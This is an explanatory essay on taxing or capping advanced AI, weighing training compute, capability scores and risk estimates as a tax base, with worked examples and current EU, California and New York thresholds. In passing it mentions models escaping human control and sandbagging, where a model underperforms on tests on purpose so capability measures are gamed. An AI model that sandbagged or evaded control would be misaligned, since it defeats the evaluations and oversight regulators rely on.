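# Choosing what to tax or cap in AI: compute, capabilities or estimated risk

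## What a corrective tax or cap needs

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms other people, set equal to the harm done by one more unit of the activity. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1920. Taxes on tobacco and carbon emissions are familiar examples. A cap is a legal limit on the amount of the activity. Either tool could in principle reduce the dangers from advanced AI, such as people using a powerful model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or a model escaping human control. But both must apply to something officials can measure, and nobody can measure danger directly. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, and an estimate of the harm it may cause.

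### Pigou's remedy

The argument starts from the externality, a cost that a person or company imposes on others and does not pay. Suppose a factory emits ten tonnes of smoke a week, and each tonne costs the neighbours $45 in laundry and doctors' bills. The owner could filter out the first tonne for $10, the second for $20, and each further tonne for $10 more than the one before. Without a tax the owner filters nothing, because the neighbours pay the $45.

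Now the government charges $45 per tonne. The owner filters out four tonnes, at $10, $20, $30 and $40, since each costs less than the tax would. Filtering a fifth would cost $50, so the owner pays the tax on the remaining six. The filtering costs $100 in all and spares the neighbours $180. Nobody in government had to know the price of a filter. Six tonnes of smoke remain, and on these numbers they should, because removing another would cost more than it saved. (Whether the neighbours ever see the $270 in revenue is a separate question.)

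The $45 is the marginal damage, the expected harm from one more unit of the activity, and the tax needs to be close to it to work well. At $15 a tonne, the owner filters out only one tonne. At $95, the owner filters out nine, spending $450 to prevent $405 of harm to the neighbours, which leaves the town as a whole worse off than with no tax.

### Base, rate, and price or quantity

The base of a tax or cap is the measured quantity it applies to, here tonnes of smoke. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets out three requirements for the base of a corrective tax. Officials must be able to verify it from records or reports, it must be close to the harmful activity, and the taxpayer must still be able to reduce it, since otherwise the tax cannot change behaviour.

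Suppose the government cannot measure smoke, so it taxes coal instead. Coal is then a proxy, something officials measure because they cannot observe the harm itself in time. The owner will burn less coal, which helps. But the owner no longer has any reason to fit a filter, because a filter does not reduce the tax, and may switch to a dirtier coal that gives more heat per taxed tonne. Smoke could then increase even though the owner pays the tax in full.

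The rate of a corrective tax, meaning the amount charged per unit of the base, should equal the marginal damage. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, quotes the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who observed in 1971 that a reasonable money estimate of that damage is usually hard to obtain. Their point was general and applies to harms far more ordinary than an AI catastrophe.

A regulator can also set a quantity instead of a price. A cap of six tonnes would leave the town with the same amount of smoke as the $45 tax. The tax and the cap are no longer equivalent when the regulator is unsure of the costs and benefits. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the better choice in that case depends on how steeply the costs and benefits each change with quantity. Kang adds that a ceiling on quantity gives the best worst-case result when the regulator knows only the average harm per unit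 and not whose use does the most harm.

### Catastrophic risk as an externality

It is fair to ask whether the danger from AI fits this framework, because the harm has not happened. Faivre and Cen consider whether each of eight kinds of harm from AI is an externality, from higher electricity prices near data centres to discrimination in hiring. One of the eight is catastrophic risk, which they define as irreversible, high-impact damage through loss of control or severe misuse. They count it as an externality because developers keep the gains from building the most powerful models while the risk spreads across society and future generations. A developer therefore leaves most of the risk out of its decisions about how large a model to train and whether to release it. The developer's own staff would also suffer in a catastrophe, but they are a tiny share of the people exposed.

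They also count public fear, and whatever society spends in response to it, as a cost that arises even if no catastrophe occurs. Developers often benefit from advertising how powerful their models are, which can feed the fear. This cost seems real, but it is of little use for designing a tax. Fear depends on news and marketing and may not match how dangerous a model is, so a charge proportional to fear would not steer developers toward safer models.

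That leaves the expected harm. Faivre and Cen describe the capability, the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative, and note that rare events are hard to quantify in advance. The harm to the factory's neighbours can be measured from their laundry bills, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe. A few years without one are almost as likely if the yearly chance is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 100,000, yet the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Cyberattacks, which they list separately, pose a milder version of the problem. Victims can add up their losses from past attacks, but before a model's release nobody knows which of its capabilities attackers will exploit or who the attackers will be.

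For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the unusually high profits of large developers. They concede that this would not price the harm of any particular act, so it is not a corrective tax. If catastrophic risk is an externality, that is a reason to want a corrective tax, but the regulator still has to find a tax base. That base will have to be something that happens before the harm.

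### From training compute to harm

Those events begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would occupy about 53,000 A100s for a week.

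More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors during training and testing. Researchers call the observed relationships scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable: they can do more tasks, and harder ones. The developer then deploys the model, with or without safeguards, and gives some group of people access. Harm follows if somebody misuses the model or the model itself behaves badly, and the defences around it fail.

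Each of these links is imperfect, which is why Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They point out that capabilities can appear to jump while loss falls gradually, and that on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. How much harm a capability causes also depends on conditions that have little to do with the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope with an attack.

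A measure closer to the harm is more relevant but worse in almost every other respect. Suppose a developer offers a model through a monitored service, then a month later also publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. The release changes neither the training compute nor any earlier score, but it may change the risk a great deal. An official who wants to account for that change has to estimate risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe such estimates as the ideal measure in theory but still highly unreliable in practice. They consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

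Training compute can also be measured earliest, because a developer can calculate it before training starts from the model's planned design and the amount of data. Testers can't measure capabilities until the model exists. The number of users becomes clear only after release, and the harm only after it has happened. A risk estimate can be made at any stage, but one made before training relies on guesses about capabilities, users and harm.

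### Judging a base

Five criteria for judging every candidate follow from this. The most important is the link to harm, meaning whether reducing the taxed or capped quantity also reduces the danger. The coal tax shows how a base can fail this criterion.

A corrective tax or cap also needs to apply to something that is easy to measure, and a proposal that doesn't can fail before anyone argues about the rate. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asking what would count as one robot, or how anyone would identify one token (a unit of text, such as a word, that a language model processes).

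Outside verification matters because the developer benefits from a low measurement. A company that rents out chips can count the operations a customer runs without seeing the design of the customer's model. Checking a capability score requires much more access to the model, and perhaps rerunning the tests.

The measurement must be available while the developer can still act differently, which for irreversible harm means before the harm occurs. It must also be hard to game, so that a developer can't easily change the measured number without changing the harm. Developers could game capability tests by choosing ones on which a model does badly, or by making the model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training compute is harder to game in this way because, for a given design and training method, a smaller training run generally produces a less capable model.

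Heim and Koessler graded a longer list of measures on these points and some others. Their grades for the relevant measures follow, with the number of users as a proxy for deployment.

| Measure | Link to harm | Ease of measurement | Outside verification | When available | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Before training | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | After training, before release | Low to medium |
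| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Medium | Sometimes before release | High |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Before training | Medium |
| Harm itself | High | Low | Medium | After the event | Medium |

Two researchers made these judgements in 2024 and call them a first pass. The number of users does not quite fit the general pattern, as it is fairly close to the harm and easy to count. But the count comes late, and it misses a model that is stolen or escapes control before release. Risk estimates may be easier to game than their grade suggests once money is involved. Koessler and colleagues warn that even a simple limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

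### Thresholds and charges

Heim and Koessler's purpose was also different. They wanted a measure on which to set a threshold, a level of the base above which duties begin. Unlike a tax, a threshold charges nothing per unit. Suppose the town requires any factory that emits more than five tonnes of smoke to keep a log. The owner of the ten-tonne factory gains nothing by cutting one tonne, because the factory must still keep a log, but an owner at 5.2 tonnes can avoid the requirement by cutting 0.2. A tax of $45 a tonne would give both owners a reason to cut each tonne.

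So far, laws that use training compute use it as a threshold, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Heim and Koessler defend compute only in this role, as an initial filter for finding models worth a closer look. They would then use capability tests and risk assessments to determine which safeguards a model needs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes much the same argument.

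This does not support a compute tax. A filter can use a crude proxy because a later stage corrects its errors. If the filter flags a harmless model, the regulator examines it, finds nothing, and lets it go. A tax has no later stage unless the law adds one, such as a refund for models that prove safe, so any error in the proxy makes the tax too high or too low. Faivre and Cen also expect firms to restructure around any cutoff in compute or model size, which would weaken a tax that starts only above some size.

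As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a tax on AI risk, capability or training compute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists taxes that American local, state and federal governments have adopted, proposed or could adopt. Their bases include electricity, chips, personal data, tokens, robotaxis and layoffs, but none of the 34 taxes risk, capability or training compute. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government found that governments abroad were eager to tax AI but unable to define what they would tax. Much of that debate is about raising revenue rather than correction. The Tax Policy Center points out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base.

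The nearest thing in force to a corrective tax on AI is probably Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centres consume. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as the first statewide tax of its kind in the United States. Legislators kept the state's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment in the same deal, and *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) calls the result essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for. The tax puts a price on electricity use, which rises with computing. But electricity use is a poor measure of danger, because two models can draw the same power in training and differ entirely in what they can do, who can use them, and what safeguards they have.

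## The case for charging or capping training compute

Training compute counts only the operations that went into making one model, whereas a data centre's electricity use also covers unrelated work such as storing photos. Supporters consider training compute the most practical quantity to regulate because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and few companies use it on a large scale.

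### Counting the operations

A rough estimate of training compute needs only two numbers, the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. Parameters are the values that training adjusts. For most language models, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

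Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Its training compute is about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

An outsider can reach the same figure from the hardware. Suppose a cloud company rented the developer 40,000 A100 chips for 12 weeks. At their rated speed, the chips would have performed about 9.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of their rated speed, they would have performed about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same total as before.

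The hardware check depends on knowing that percentage. At 35% the total would be 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and at 45% it would be 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Heim and Koessler do not think the exact measurement method is critical, because the compute in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold, since few runs will fall close to it. Under a charge per FLOP, using the higher estimate instead of the lower would raise the developer's bill by more than a quarter, so the developer and the agency collecting the charge would have reason to dispute the percentage.

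They could also dispute which operations to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a broad range of data. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, because in 2024 later refinement usually took only about 1% as much compute, and many companies might refine the same model repeatedly. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A tax on pre-training alone would therefore encourage developers to move work into the untaxed later stages.

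### Why supporters choose compute

A limit on compute can cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss unknown ways a model could fail. More training compute tends to make a model better at most things, including things its developer did not plan. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and the scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. But if a skill useful for making weapons appeared that suddenly, tests on smaller models would have given little warning.

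Developers also plan large runs around a known amount of compute, so regulators can require them to protect a model against theft before training starts. Developers would likewise know the amount of a compute tax in advance and could decide to train a smaller model, whereas a charge based on test results would arrive after they had spent the money on training.

A charge or cap on training compute can also be limited to a small number of companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10<sup>26</sup> about $70 million. These figures assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A rule that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> spares universities and most startups. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that the obvious alternative,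 testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would be ruinous for startups. It also argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its size.

This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold applies to smaller and smaller companies. Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and danger.

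### From a filter to a charge

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute only as a first filter, because a cruder measure should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. Crossing a compute threshold can justify a few precautions during training, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. As an exception, Heim and Koessler might let compute alone decide the final safeguards when the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies.

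In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about how developers work, such as a requirement to register models, from rules about what developers may do. Food law has both kinds, since it requires nutrition labels and bans some ingredients. The difference matters when a compute threshold wrongly catches a harmless model. A registration rule gives the developer some paperwork, but a ban could deprive the public of a useful product, so they want careful cost-benefit analysis before a government adopts a ban.

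A charge per FLOP doesn't ban any training run, but a misdirected charge can be nearly as expensive as a misdirected ban. Suppose the rate is $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The developer in the example above owes $36 million, on top of about $25 million for the compute at Heim and Koessler's prices. A second developer trains a model of the same size, adds much stronger safeguards, and shows in tests that the model is no help in making weapons, but also owes $36 million. A third uses a better training method to reach the first model's capabilities with half the compute, and owes $18 million. The charge gives all three a reason to train with less compute, but none can lower its bill by making its model safer.

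Supporters of a charge can fairly reply that a tax need not be right for each model to be better than no tax. If larger runs raise expected harm on average, charging for them pushes developers toward runs with less expected harm. But this reasoning most clearly supports a low rate, because the harm done by charging the wrong models rises with the rate. Heim and Koessler do not propose a tax, but their exception might also allow a higher rate on the very largest runs, where the taxpayers are few and rich.

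A refund could supply the missing second stage. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes a deposit that an AI company would get back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. Waiting for problems is not much use against a catastrophe, because the refund would be withheld only after the catastrophe had happened. A government could instead collect a deposit per FLOP and return it when the model passed capability tests. That would reward safer models, but only as reliably as the tests identified them.

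### Thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest of the main legal thresholds, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider may also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, which is the sort of second stage Heim and Koessler want. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users.

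Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The number dates from 2023, when it picked out roughly the most advanced models. France and Germany have since pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission could raise it without a wider reform of the Act. In April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold appears to remain at 10<sup>25</sup>. The Act's 2026 amendments include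 a delay for "high-risk" systems (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*), but these are a separate category that depends mainly on how people use AI.

It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall as training methods improve. Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also bring more small companies above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. A compute tax would face the same dispute, with more money at stake.

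California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), took effect on 1 January 2026. The 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model would therefore face duties in Europe but not in California. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used the same threshold. It was originally meant for future models, and as of July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of none officially reported above it.

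The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the compute threshold. Like the EU, California counts the compute used for later refinement as well as for the original run. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

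SB 53 also requires a state department to review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does best on these points. The reviewers must also keep the law aimed at the most advanced models, but the listed factors do not include how closely the measure tracks danger.

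Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold and $500 million revenue test as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the revenue test replaced a compute-based definition of large developers.

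New York will also make large developers share the cost of the office that administers the law. This is closer to a charge than anything in the EU or California thresholds. But it is a regulatory fee rather than a corrective tax, because the total depends on the office's expenses and not on the harm that training might cause.

### Hard caps on training

A developer above any of these thresholds may still train a model of any size if it fulfils the duties, whereas a hard cap would stop the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide "pause button" that blocks training above a set amount of compute. It would apply to chipmakers, data centres and chip buyers as well as AI developers. Governments would set the limits and could restrict the production and export of chips. Sellers would check their customers, and some chips would not work without a licence or beyond a fixed number of operations.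 Auditors would look for hidden chips and training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where employers withhold money in advance and inspectors check the accounts later. They admit that some of the hardware is not ready.

They mention a figure of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which they take from other regulatory proposals, where crossing it leads to closer scrutiny. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit using broad capability tests. For instance, if a new model matched an older one with half the compute, the panel might halve the limit. So the cap would still depend on tests, but the panel wouldn't use them to decide whether a particular model was safe.

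A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would limit new models to far less compute than the largest current training runs use. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the largest runs were approaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about a hundred times the cap.

A draft treaty from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a still lower limit. Member countries would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The prohibition would apply to developers of every size. In 2024, Heim and Koessler already placed the most advanced models between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at least ten times the proposed limit.

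At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs about $700,000 and one of 10<sup>22</sup> about $7,000. Compute rules that start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would probably affect only a few rich companies, but at these lower thresholds inspectors would also have to keep track of universities and small firms.

But a low cap would take longer to become obsolete. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could match today's runs of 10<sup>26</sup> in about two and a half years, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> could do so in about five years. The treaty would also prohibit some AI research, which might slow this improvement.

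### Tradable allowances

A government could also limit compute by handing out allowances and letting companies trade them, as many countries do with carbon emissions. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI, but their aims are efficiency, lower emissions and a better chance for academics and small companies, not protection against catastrophe. Their system would cover inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, but not training, because they fear that capping training would damage research.

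The proposed trading scheme would apply to companies that use more than a certain number of FLOP, which the proposal does not specify. Each company would receive free allowances equal to its existing computing use multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and an adjustment factor. If the factor is 1, a company that needs 25% more energy per operation than the benchmark would get enough allowances for 80% of its existing computing, and would have to buy more allowances or cut back. A company that needs 20% less energy than the benchmark would get enough for 125% and could sell the surplus.

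Using a simple model, Bornstein and Bedi prove that trading allowances reduces computing. A company gains from better performance as it uses more operations, *x*, but each operation costs *a*. Without trading, its best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>, where *k* describes how quickly errors fall as computing increases. With allowances at a price *b* per operation, the best choice becomes (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7. The price works like a tax because every operation uses up an allowance the company could have sold.

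The proof treats a company's free allowances as fixed, but under the proposal they depend on how much computing the company does, perhaps averaged over two years. A company that computes more now would therefore receive more allowances later, which weakens the incentive to cut back. It also means total computing could keep growing, and the scheme would mostly limit energy per operation.

A cap-and-trade scheme meant to reduce catastrophic risk would have to cover training compute and fix the total. Companies that valued compute most could then buy allowances from the others, but nothing would stop one company from using the whole total on a single run. If governments allowed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year, ten companies could each train a model with 10<sup>26</sup>, or one company could buy all the allowances and train a single model with 10<sup>27</sup>. The second outcome is probably worse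 if the main worry is what the most powerful model can do, and preventing it would take a separate cap on each run.

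## The case for measured capability

Even a separate cap on each training run would limit only compute, which matters because of what it produces. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its training took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>24</sup>. Supporters of measured capability want to tax or cap what a model can do in tests, however little compute its developer used to train it.

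The difference grows as training methods improve. At the earlier rate of $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a developer that trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP owes $100 million. If algorithms keep improving at the earlier rate, another developer could soon match that model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would owe $10 million. The second model would be as dangerous as the first unless society's defences had improved in the meantime. A charge based on test results would be the same for both. It would also reflect improvements made after pre-training, which a tax on pre-training compute misses.

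The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) weighs the main measures much as Koessler and colleagues do. The Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, adds that a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models and give evaluators too many large harmless ones to test. It calls capability an effective compromise between compute and risk, but concedes that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people use a model after release. However, the comparison covers thresholds that companies set for themselves, and any tax would fall on the Forum's members.

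### General indices

A capability measure can be a general index, which combines many tests into one number, or a test of one dangerous ability. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It draws on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. Comparing models is difficult because benchmarks soon become too easy and two models have often been tested on different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adapting a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

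The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the original paper there were 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

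Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. How much a point adds to a test score depends on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallow slope and ARC-AGI has a steeper one. A model that improves from 145 to 150 raises its expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

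The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, has a more natural unit, human working time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely predicted the logarithm of the time horizon, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the ECI roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

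Neither measure tracks danger specifically. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field, so a model that excelled at virology and little else might owe almost nothing. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results, even for models that have not changed, so a law would have to specify which version of the index counted. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks and produces scores that are not directly comparable with the public ones.

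### Tests of specific dangers

Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, mostly use narrower tests. A company starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular harm might come about. It identifies the ability that the harm depends on, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, and decides in advance what level would be too high. It then tests each new model by asking it questions, having experts try to get dangerous help from it, or running an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

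If a model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also commit each company to pausing if it cannot make the safeguards adequate.

A model either crosses one of these thresholds or does not, which makes them an awkward basis for a tax. Like the town's logging rule, a fixed charge for crossing one would give a developer well past it no reason to make small improvements.

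An uplift study could provide a finer measure. Suppose 2% of untrained volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task on their own, 6% with the help of model A, and 10% with model B. Model A adds four percentage points and model B adds eight, so if the stand-in is realistic, B would create twice as many extra successes as A among the same number of would-be attackers. ECI scores of 130 and 150 can't be interpreted this way. But an uplift study covers only a danger that somebody has thought to test for, while a general index can reflect unexpected abilities if they affect its benchmarks.

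### Why a tax needs more than a ranking

A threshold needs only an ordering of models. If a law covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5, it doesn't matter that Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 while the original paper put it at about 2.6. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones available, sets one of its cut-offs at a gap of 12 ECI points. To repeat the analysis on other scales, it uses the cut-off at the same percentile of papers, which is 94.7 points on Arena Elo and 5.0 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. All three cut-offs therefore pick out about the same share of papers.

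A tax multiplies the score by a sum of money, so it needs a cardinal scale, one where equal steps represent equal differences in capability. Ho and colleagues note that their data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. For example, adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted test scores unchanged. At $1 million per ECI point, models at 130 and 150 would owe $130 million and $150 million. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from the whole scale, the same models would owe $30 million and $50 million.

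That much is easy to fix. The law could charge only for points above a named model, and if Epoch AI doubled all the numbers the government could halve the rate. It is much harder to correct for a change of scale that stretches some steps more than others. Take three models with ECIs of 130, 140 and 150. With five points to a doubling, the time horizon quadruples at each step, so suppose the horizons are 1, 4 and 16 hours. A government could tax either measure:

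| Model | ECI | Tax at $1 million per point above 120 | Time horizon | Tax at $10 million per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | $10 million | 1 hour | $10 million |
| B | 140 | $20 million | 4 hours | $40 million |
| C | 150 | $30 million | 16 hours | $160 million |

Both scales rank the models in the same order, and A's tax is the same on each, but C's is more than five times as high on the second. The incentive to stop at B differs even more, because a developer that does so instead of going on to C saves $10 million under the ECI tax and $120 million under the other.

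The right scale depends on how harm grows with capability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and expected harm could easily be one of them. If harm depends on how long an attack a model can carry out unaided, hours may be a better unit than ECI points. If most of the danger arrives with one particular skill, neither scale is adequate.

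A government could set a fixed charge for each band of scores on a capability index. The index would then only need to rank models, but officials would have to estimate the harm from models in each band, and the index was supposed to make those estimates unnecessary.

### The Oxford survey

Experts seem to prefer capability to compute, at least for thresholds. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published the survey by Schuett and colleagues in August 2025, about a year after they conducted it. Of the 379 people they invited, 268 belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD on AI policy and 111 were other AI researchers. The 166 who took part could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

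On average, survey respondents supported capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), and were close to neutral on training compute thresholds (0.28). They disagreed more about the statement on compute than about any other in the survey. Respondents from the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, leaned slightly against using compute even to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the other respondents favoured it (0.79).

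This is weaker support for a capability tax than it first appears. The survey defined a capability threshold as a level of capability together with adequate safeguards, so agreeing with it did not mean agreeing to judge models on capability alone. Respondents also tended to agree that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). They were lukewarm about defining thresholds as numbers, or even ranges of numbers (0.62), and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. A capability tax would need a numerical score for each model, whereas a panel of experts can decide that a model is too dangerous without one.

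### Limits on the pace of improvement

Some recent proposals would limit how fast capability grows instead of how high it can go. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require developers to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to the development of advanced models.

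Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the draft the first bill to tackle the pace of AI development directly. They think the clause and another on human oversight would together, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also place government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. It has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The text may still change, since the sponsors were asking experts for comments in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

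An ordinary cap on capability only requires ranking models, but a limit on growth requires comparing the sizes of improvements, so it has the same problem as a tax. The clause that Hashim and colleagues quote does not name a scale. Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 4 hours. A limit of 10 ECI points a year would allow a horizon of 16 hours after one year and 64 after two. A limit of 12 extra hours a year would also allow 16 hours after one year, but only 28 after two.

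A limit of ten ECI points a year would be a real restriction, because the trend that Ho and colleagues found in 2025 was roughly 15 points a year, equivalent to a time horizon growing about 7.6-fold a year.

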